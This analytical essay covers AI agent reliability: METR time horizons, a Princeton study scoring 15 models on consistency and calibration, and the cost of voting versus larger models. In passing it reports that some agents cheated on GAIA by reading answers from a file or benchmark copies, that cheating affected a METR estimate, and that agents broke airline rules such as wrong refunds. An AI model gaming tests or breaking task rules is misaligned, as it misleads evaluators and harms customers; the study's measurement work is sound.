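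The argument about key tokens shows that a long answer is not necessarily risky. It is less reassuring about agents, because a step in an agent's task, such as choosing which booking to cancel, is more like a key token than an ordinary one. A job with ten times as many bookings probably involves about ten times as many such decisions.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures task length on software work, which is closer to real use than running sums. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR's current set has 228 tasks, each with an automatic scorer. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. Where too few attempts succeed, an expert's estimate takes their place, as it does for 29% of the tasks. METR then runs each model on the tasks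 and fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the odds of success are even, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven. In nine months, the length of task completed half the time grew nearly fivefold, while the length completed 80% of the time less than doubled.

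### What a constant failure rate predicts

Ord's original half-life model gives a definite prediction for this ratio. An agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task it can complete with probability q is

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 80%, this is 0.322 × h, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The table gives the corresponding ratios for stricter standards. It also shows how long agents would take to reach each standard on tasks they now complete half the time, if horizons keep doubling every seven months, as METR first estimated, or every four months.

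| Success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 6.6 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 69 | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 99.9% | 693 | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

These waits can be used to estimate roughly how much redundancy is worth. As calculated earlier, an ideal vote of three components that each err 1% of the time reduces errors 34-fold. That reduction would be equivalent to about five doublings of the horizon, or 20 months of progress at the faster pace. The real benefit is much smaller because errors coincide.

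The waits are probably too short if the true curve is not exponential. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the constant-rate model. A lower k makes success fall faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Stronger models had lower failure rates, but their k was no closer to the human value. On this evidence, training has moved the whole curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape, so the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon.

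At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1,200 times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute, compared with nearly nine minutes if its failure rate were constant. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

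The Weibull curve can't be right for humans at high success rates. People in METR's data completed tasks of about an hour and a half roughly half the time. With k = 0.37, they would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. These curves are therefore unsuitable for deciding whether an agent can safely be left alone with work that needs 99% reliability.

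### Why the gap is so wide

The mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length, mentioned earlier, can produce a ratio of eleven on its own, so the ratio does not mean that Claude Opus 4.5 fails most often at the beginning of a task.

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate while working on a task, with a half-life of 18 hours on the 60% of tasks that are easy and 30 minutes on the 40% that are hard. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon is 28 minutes, almost exactly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon is short because some brief tasks are hard, and the 50% horizon is long because the agent rarely fails on easy tasks. On the easy tasks alone, its 80% horizon would be almost six hours, so a user who could tell which tasks were easy could get far more reliable work on them than the averages suggest.

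Zhao proves more generally that whenever METR's fitted curve has a 50% horizon at least four times as long as its 80% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly the same curve. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the same data differently. It treats the time a task takes humans as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess player's rating, instead of a series of chances to fail. In its simplest form, this account corresponds to β = 1, which makes the 50% horizon exactly four times as long as the 80% horizon. That ratio fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Claude Opus 4.5.

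Repeated runs show that the example with two kinds of task is still too simple. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding in four separate runs is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The horizon for succeeding in all four runs would then be four times shorter than the horizon for succeeding in a single run. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) in which the horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. An agent's results on a given task are therefore more consistent than constant failure rates imply, and there are more tasks that it nearly always or nearly never completes.

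Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI take any rising shape, and found that the curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The flat stretch also makes an 80% horizon in this range hard to measure. If a model succeeds about equally often on tasks of five minutes and 25 minutes, a few more failures can move the estimate from one to the other.

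### How certain are the 80% horizons?

Researchers disagree about 80% horizons by a factor of ten or more. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed each task to be harder or easier than its length suggests, and calculated the chance of success on a randomly chosen task. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from METR's 15 minutes to 0.8. For the newest model in the data, the method gave about five minutes. A commenter on the post put METR's figure at 42 minutes for a model believed to be Claude Opus 4.5.

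A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. According to the reply, one likely reason for the difference is that Moss treats guessed task times as measured ones. The guesses are so noisy that tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. The dispute barely affects the growth rate, because a stricter measure shortens every AI model's horizon by a similar factor.

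METR's estimates are uncertain too. In a January note on their limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower end of the interval for that model's 50% horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, so the ratio of eleven could be partly chance. According to the forum post *how to game the metr plot*, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that decided most rankings in 2025.

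Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A single number for each model can therefore be badly wrong for a particular job.

### How fast the 80% horizon is growing

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, or about seven months. Growth has since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and Moss found that the 50% horizon was doubling every 4.3 months. The small gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 at the 80% level is therefore a poor guide to the trend across many models.

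METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the newest models have reached that limit. METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and METR could only say that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. A month later, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of 24 depending on how cheating was treated. The 80% horizon is well below the 50% horizon, so METR's tasks can measure it for longer as models improve, although the flat stretch below 30 minutes made it hard to measure for earlier models.

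METR's horizon has grown much faster than Coveney and Succi's exponent implies. By the estimates in *The Scaling Paradox*, seven months of progress in compute and training methods was equivalent to about a fourfold increase in compute. METR's horizon doubled in the same time. If a doubled horizon means a halved failure rate, the exponent for failure rate was about 0.5, ten times as large as the exponent for loss.

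### Where the gains come from

That calculation wrongly attributes the whole improvement to training compute and more efficient training methods. Models also began to reason at length before answering, which uses extra compute on every task. METR measures horizons by the time a human would need, not the time the model takes, so a model can achieve a longer horizon by using more compute on each attempt, with no change in its training.

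The type of training changed too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which began with a small share of compute that developers could increase quickly. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' spending. If that is right, the recent pace reflects a one-time shift in how developers use compute, as well as how much they use.

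Changes to the test also affect the numbers. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new software for running the models. Its estimates for the 14 models it remeasured shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier margins of error. Agents also depend on a harness for their tools and context, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter.

According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Redundancy is also meant to increase reliability, so it can have less to add to newer models. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained repeatedly on its own solutions. As its single answers became more accurate, a majority vote added less and less.

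## Fifteen models measured for reliability

METR's time horizons summarise average success rates. They do not show whether a model would get the same result if it repeated a task, or whether it can tell when it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured both for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The group concludes that accuracy improved greatly over those two years, but reliability improved only slightly.

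This seems to favour redundancy, since buyers can't just wait for a more reliable model. But an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it under one of the study's main measures, and repeating the task doesn't help such an agent.

### How the tests worked

The models worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that people find easy but that take several steps, such as finding a fact on the web and combining it with figures from a file. In τ-bench, the model serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

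To measure consistency, they had each agent do every task five times with identical instructions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token. The remaining differences between runs come from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. Reasoning models don't offer this setting and were run with their defaults.

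To measure robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and compared accuracy with the normal runs. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitate hurried users, producing questions such as "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". In other runs, software simulated tool failures such as timeouts, or changed data formats, for example by renaming fields and writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.

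Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its performance, so each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. To measure safety, GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated how serious they were.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and is not a probability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody has yet settled the definition of failure or the operating conditions for AI agents, and present their scores as a working substitute.

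### Why steady failure counts as consistency

If a share p of the runs of a task succeed, the outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent fails every run of one task, succeeds in half the runs of a second and succeeds in every run of a third. Its scores are (−1)² = 1, 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, which average 0.67. The first task counts as fully consistent although the agent never completes it.

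With five runs, a task with four successes or four failures scores 0.36, and a three-two split scores 0.04. With few runs, agents look slightly too consistent because runs can agree by chance. A task that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over many sets of five runs it would average 0.2.

The first version of the paper had a mistake in this formula that gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes that version and reports scores from 30% to 75%. Because of the mistake, those scores are just the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, uses the corrected formula and lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

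The next table shows how redundancy could affect reliability at different success rates, if runs are independent and all the wrong ones give the same answer.

| Success rate per run | Consistency score | Majority of five is right | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 5.8% | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 94% | 99.97% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

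Tasks with success rates of 20% and 80% have the same consistency score. Voting makes the agent more consistent on both, but it helps only on the 80% task. On the 20% task, it makes failure almost certain. A developer who adds voting and sees the consistency score rise therefore cannot conclude that the system has improved. The last column shows what a perfect checker could achieve.

### Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 on the same tasks

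Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for part of this is that repeated failure also counts as consistency. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², so one that is right 17% of the time scores at least 0.44, while one that is right half the time could score zero. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones because, according to the paper, they failed the harder ones every time.

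The score can be misleading on its own. On the 26 airline tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded almost three times as often as Claude 3 Haiku but was hardly more consistent. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives a success rate of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761, and its *GPT-5.2* page gives 60.3% and 0.795.

These figures are precise enough to show how many tasks had mixed results. The paper describes five runs per task, but five runs on each of 26 tasks could not produce these figures. Three runs per task fit all four exactly. If there were three runs, the tasks divide as follows.

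| Result over three runs | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 1 to 3 tasks | 12 or 13 tasks |
| Mixed | 7 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Failed every time | 16 to 18 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks |

The gap between the two consistency scores comes from a single task. The models differ far more in how often they succeeded, since Haiku's consistency came mostly from repeated failure and GPT-5.2's mostly from repeated success.

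Choosing among the three runs could improve results only on the mixed tasks. A perfect checker would have raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 60% to about 70%, and Haiku's from 21% to between 31% and 38%. Even with a perfect checker, three runs of Haiku would have succeeded far less often than one run of GPT-5.2. A majority vote would have given GPT-5.2 either 58% or 65%, depending on how many of its mixed tasks succeeded twice. The comparison between the two models is evidence against replacing a strong model with repeated runs of a weak one on this kind of work, though 26 tasks are a small sample, and more runs or a higher temperature might have produced some successes on the tasks that failed three times.

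Voting is harder to use in real customer service, because each run can cancel a booking or pay a refund, and a later vote does not undo that. The system would have to run its attempts on copies of the database and apply only the chosen result, or vote on each action before carrying it out.

Consistent failure can also come from the software around the model. When Princeton audited the program that ran the GAIA tests, it found that agents had failed every task involving an Excel file because a software component was missing. Voting would not have solved those tasks, and a better model might not have either, but a small repair to the program fixed the fault.

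### What improved and what did not

The dashboard has scores for all 15 agents. The table divides them into three groups of five by accuracy and gives the average of each group.

| Measure | Least accurate five | Middle five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
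| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Share of tasks without a broken rule | 85% | 93% | 97% |

Accuracy more than doubles from the first group to the last, while overall reliability rises by 0.12. Outcome consistency is lowest in the middle group, as expected if weak agents fail consistently and strong ones succeed consistently. This affects how to read the trend over time, because models that went from consistent failure to consistent success would end with about the same consistency score they started with, even though their users would be much better off.

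Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, improved most. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found clear gains in recent models, especially the Claude models, although agents remained overconfident on the airline tasks.

Discrimination improved much less. It measures how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but on GAIA discrimination stagnated and in some recent models got worse. This matters for redundancy because a system without tests might use the agent's own confidence to pick among its attempts. Even the best agent on the dashboard scored only 0.75. Because the score compares successes and failures on different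 tasks, an agent could score 0.75 by recognising hard tasks, without being able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

Agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but that test may have been too easy. The software marked a fifth of tool calls to fail, then retried each up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the published code outline, only about one call in 50 would have reached the agent as a failure. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more. The worst agent on the dashboard kept only 76% of its normal accuracy, and the best kept 96%. A system could run a task with several wordings and take a vote on the answers, although varying the prompt hardly helped the program-writing models that Nogueira and colleagues tested.

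Agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. The dashboard's scores imply that their resource use typically varied by roughly 20% to 40% around the average, which makes a system of many repeated calls harder to budget for.

Newer models broke rules much less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so in 5%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all models. A language model judged the violations, so some judgments may be mistaken.

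### How large is the gap?

The headline result depends partly on how the overall score combines its parts. About 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the least and most accurate groups comes from predictability, which the study scores as

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. The score can therefore rise simply because the agent succeeds more often, even if it learns nothing about its own failures. This weakens the paper's claim that its measures are independent of accuracy. It does not weaken the conclusion that reliability lags behind, because the average of consistency and robustness alone rises by only 0.05 between the two groups.

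The gap also depends on the task. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a general benchmark, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable but reliability is lagging* (2026) uses an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer models. It reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one seventh as fast on customer service, the reverse of the order in the final paper. Either the article swapped the two figures or later corrections changed the result, so neither rate is safe to quote for a single benchmark.

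Princeton made substantial corrections to GAIA for the final version. Some agents had been able to read the right answers in a file on the test machine, and many had looked them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The general trend held after Princeton blocked both.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

When a model makes mistakes, it matters whether it fails on the same tasks each time or at random. A developer can send the tasks that an agent always fails to a person, but has to check everything if the failures are unpredictable. Some critics see no need to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim certainty every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that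 researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

In their post on the first version, Rabanser and colleagues say that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their results, which would give perfect reliability in about three years.

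That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself imply slow progress. If failure rates halved as often as METR's time horizons have recently doubled, about every four months, each tenfold reduction would take 13 months. The Princeton scores suggest a much slower pace on GAIA, but they don't measure failure rates, since a model that fails the same task every time loses accuracy but not consistency.

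The reply is strongest for predictability. Higher accuracy eventually makes an agent consistent, since its outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.96 at 99% accuracy, but it does not ensure that the agent recognises its remaining failures. An airline processing 10,000 refunds at 99% accuracy would still get about 100 wrong, with no indication of which ones.

### What the study cannot separate

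The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in one harness per benchmark. The ARC-AGI-3 results and the Excel fault both suggest a different harness could change the scores considerably. Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability may no longer hold after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, and adding a vote or a checker would be such a change.

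Setting the temperature to zero removed a major source of variation. Rabanser and colleagues warn that they may therefore have overestimated the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature to be accurate. For a voting system, a higher temperature could help or hurt. It produces more varied attempts, which give a checker more to choose from, but it can also make each attempt less likely to succeed.

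The study also compares models by release date and type, without controlling for how much training each received. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. As with METR's horizons, the gains reflect both better training and longer reasoning, and developers publish few details of either. Rabanser and colleagues say that only experiments controlling for model size, training data and harness could show whether reliability comes with scale. Recent models became more accurate much faster than they became more reliable by these measures, but the results don't show how much reliability a developer could gain by spending more on training.

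## Many cheap calls against one larger model: the costs

Most experiments with voting count samples instead of dollars, so comparing the cost of redundancy with the cost of training takes some reconstruction.

### The same computation, spent two ways

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, were early to compare a smaller and a larger model at equal computation. They gave 500 competition mathematics questions to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and to a model with about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model answered each question once. The smaller one could use the computation it saved to write several separate answers, revise an answer repeatedly, or search through partial solutions while another model scored each step.

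The size of this saving depends on how heavily people will use the model. By the usual approximations, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and use takes two per parameter for each token the model generates. A model M times as large costs M times as much in both respects. For the totals to match, the smaller model can use

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

times the computation of a single answer on each question. R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime, divided by the number of tokens in its training text. The table shows the result for M = 14 and the three values of R in the study.

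| R | Budget per question, in single answers from the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

If the model is used little, most of the money goes into training, so skipping the larger training run frees a large budget for each question. With heavy use, that saving is spread over many questions, and the budget for each one buys little more than 14 answers from the smaller model, about the price of one answer from the larger model.

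Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the smaller model got them right. On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with extra computation generally beat the larger model, and on the easiest it did so even with heavy use. On the hardest questions, the extra computation helped very little, and the larger model did better. They expect many commercial services to generate far more tokens than the training text contains, so the table row least favourable to redundancy may describe the most common case in practice.

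Several choices also helped the smaller model. The larger one was used without voting or revision, although it would probably have gained from them. The researchers enlarged it without giving it more training text, which is not the most efficient way to use a training budget. They drew 2,048 samples per question to measure difficulty but left that computation out of the comparison. They also had to train PaLM 2 specially to revise answers and check steps, because ordinary prompting did not work well.

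Later results for small models look more impressive. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, helped by a reward model that scored its steps. The best search method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the question. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and also found that no strategy was best in every case. A developer therefore has to pay for some experiments before saving any money.

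### Two small models and one of 70 billion parameters

Sampling two different models can be much cheaper than sampling one of them many more times. In *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system called ModelSwitch. It splits a fixed number of samples equally between the models and starts with the stronger one. If all of that model's answers agree, the system accepts the answer and stops. Otherwise it samples the second model and takes a vote, giving more weight to models with consistent answers and a better record.

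The main example uses Gemma-2-9B (nine billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (eight billion) on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions. Chen and colleagues report the number of samples but no prices, so the last column of the table gives costs estimated from the number of parameters, assuming all answers are equally long.

| System | Samples | Accuracy | Computation, relative to one answer from the 70B model |
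|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 68.7% | 1 |
| ModelSwitch | 7 | 69% | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| ModelSwitch | 48 | 75% | about 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, majority vote | 512 | 73.7% | about 66 |

Mixing the models clearly saves computation compared with sampling Gemma alone, since 48 samples from the mix did slightly better than 512 from Gemma. The saving against the larger model is small, because seven calls to models of this size take nearly as much computation as one call to a 70-billion-parameter model. The accuracy was also nearly the same. All the MathBench scores in the paper are consistent with a test of 300 questions, and on a test of that length 69% and 68.7% differ by one question.

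ModelSwitch reached 75% with about six times the computation of a single answer from the larger model. As with PaLM 2, the comparison allowed redundancy only for the small models. A buyer needs a comparison with a vote among six answers from the larger model, which the paper doesn't include.

The results with commercial models are more favourable. Using up to 16 samples per question, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash together scored 79.7% on MathBench, while a vote over 16 samples from Gemini 1.5 Flash alone scored 75.3%. The pair needed an average of 5.1 samples per question to beat single answers from both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it needed 2.2. If answers are equally long, the pair is cheaper than a larger model whose answers each cost more than 5.1 times as much as one of the pair's on MathBench, or 2.2 times as much on GSM8K. These models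 are now old, but a developer can run the same test with current ones.

Much of the saving comes from stopping early. With a budget of 16, the first model always gives eight answers, and the second gives eight more only if the first eight disagree. If the first model is unanimous on a share u of questions, the average number of samples is

8 + 8 × (1 − u)

The reported averages imply that the first model's answers all agreed on 85% of GSM8K questions but on only about a third of those in MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. Redundancy therefore costs least on easy questions, where the first model needs the least help.

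With two models, stopping early loses no accuracy compared with an unweighted vote of all 16 answers if the first model wins ties, because eight answers from the second model could at most produce a tie. But nothing corrects the first model when it makes the same mistake eight times. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) earlier used a similar stopping rule with single models. The rule needed up to 7.9 times fewer samples than a fixed vote, with an average loss of accuracy below 0.1%.

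More elaborate arrangements are worth using only if they beat this simple one with the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven methods, including self-criticism and debate, each with a plain vote that used as many tokens. The two models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. No method beat the vote in any of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and in six comparisons the method did significantly worse. Chen and colleagues found something similar on MMLU-Pro. Six systems in which models discuss or refine each other's answers scored between 44% and 52.6%, while the best single model scored 53% with one answer and ModelSwitch scored 63.2%.

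### How much each further error costs to remove

In theory, reducing errors by voting takes far less compute than reducing them by training. If a component that is right 90% of the time is sampled until one answer leads by k votes, raising k by one takes about 1.25 more samples and cuts the error rate about ninefold. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, cutting the error rate tenfold takes 10^20 times the training compute.

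That comparison is unfair to training because the exponent describes next-token loss, not mistakes on tasks. The growth of METR's time horizons suggested an exponent of very roughly 0.5, though part of that growth came from longer reasoning. The next table includes both exponents and shows what happens to the vote if something misleads every component at once in 1% of tasks.

| Lead | Samples per task | Error if independent | Error with 1% shared failures | Training compute for the cut in column 3, exponent 0.05 | The same, exponent 0.5 |
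|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2 × 10^18 | 67 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.14% | 1.14% | 2 × 10^37 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.015% | 1.02% | 2 × 10^56 | 430,000 |

Even with the higher exponent, training seems to cost far more than an independent vote. But shared failures keep the vote's error from falling below 1%, however many samples the developer buys. Raising the lead from one to two takes about 1.4 extra samples and removes 8.7 percentage points of error, while raising it from three to four takes almost as many extra samples and removes only 0.12 points.

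Past that point, a second model or a better source of information may help more than further votes. If the failures come from something that all the available cheap models misunderstand, the developer needs a better model, and training one can be the best option even if the return is poor.

### Paid once or paid every time

A developer pays for a training run once, whereas redundancy adds to the cost of every task. Suppose that a larger model needs an extra T dollars of training and then costs b dollars per task, and that a group of smaller models matches its reliability at a dollars per task. After V tasks, the two routes have cost

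larger model: T + b × V

smaller models: a × V

They are equal when

V = T / (a − b)

This break-even volume is the larger model's extra training cost divided by the group's extra cost per task. If the larger model costs $500 million more to train, and the group costs 3 cents per task while the larger model costs 1 cent, the break-even volume is $500 million divided by 2 cents, or 25 billion tasks. Below that, the smaller models are cheaper overall. If the group costs no more per task than the larger model, it is cheaper at any volume.

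Twenty-five billion tasks a year is about 68 million a day. A company that sells a general assistant to the public may reach that number, but a hospital group that wants a model for its own records will not. The $500 million is also modest for a leading developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*.

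The formula covers the costs to society or to a developer that trains its own models. A buyer pays only the price per call, which has to recover the training cost from all customers together. Someone with 10,000 invoices to process can therefore use the larger model without considering the 25 billion tasks, because other customers supply that volume. For this buyer, redundancy saves money only if all the cheap calls, including discarded attempts and checks, cost less than one call to the larger model. At a price ratio of ten to one, the whole system must use fewer than ten cheap calls per task.

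Prices are an imperfect guide to costs because developers can change their profit margins. Developers also offer discounts for reusing the same input text and for work that can wait. These discounts may help a system more if it sends the same prompt many times than if it sends it once.

### Waiting time and undetected errors

The calls in a vote can run at the same time, but the system must wait for the slowest. If 5% of calls are unusually slow, a batch of 48 contains at least one slow call 91% of the time. The system can ignore the last few replies, as MAKER ignores replies that run too long, but they still cost money. Rules that stop early save money but add delay, because the system must see the first answers before deciding whether to ask for more. ModelSwitch takes about twice as long on questions where the first model's answers differ. In a conversation, this delay may matter more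 than the price.

Errors that nobody notices usually matter more than either. If an undetected error does L dollars of damage and happens at a rate e, the full cost of a task is

price + e × L

Suppose a vote of cheap models costs 1 cent per task and leaves 1.1% of tasks wrong, while a larger model costs 3 cents and leaves 0.5% wrong. Counting the cost of errors, the vote is cheaper only if each error costs less than $3.33. At $50 per error, the total is 56 cents per task for the vote and 28 cents for the larger model. A wrong refund can easily cost that much, so a slightly more reliable model can be worth paying three times the price.

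Votes can also reduce the cost of human checking by showing which tasks to send to a person. At $120 an hour, one minute of a software engineer's time costs $2, a hundred times the 2-cent difference in the break-even example, so if a person checked every task, the price of the model would hardly matter. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, consistent answers were more often right for all six models, with correlations between 0.6 and 1.0. If a tenth of tasks produce a split vote and a person checks only those, the checks cost an average of 20 cents per task instead of $2. This misses unanimous mistakes, but knowing which answers to check may be worth more to a buyer than the votes' direct effect on accuracy. A single call to a better model produces no votes to compare, and models' own statements of confidence have been a poor substitute.

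### How fast are prices falling?

Price comparisons go out of date quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models with the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or software fell five- to tenfold per year. They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The software estimate uses only 19 models, and prices fell more slowly across all models.

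In this study, the cost of a given score on graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold per year among the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring ones. The groups are small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that strong models are closing the price gap that makes redundancy attractive.

At the same time, running the newest leading models became three to 18 times more expensive per year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the measured progress on the science questions with higher spending per question. Costs therefore rise for a buyer who always wants the best model, even though last year's quality gets cheaper.

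Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline using a method that statistical agencies apply to computer prices. The method compares the list prices of all models on sale after adjusting for their measured capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), but it did not fall in the last seven of those months. The prices of individual models barely moved. Buyers gained because new models arrived at about the same price as the weaker ones they replaced.

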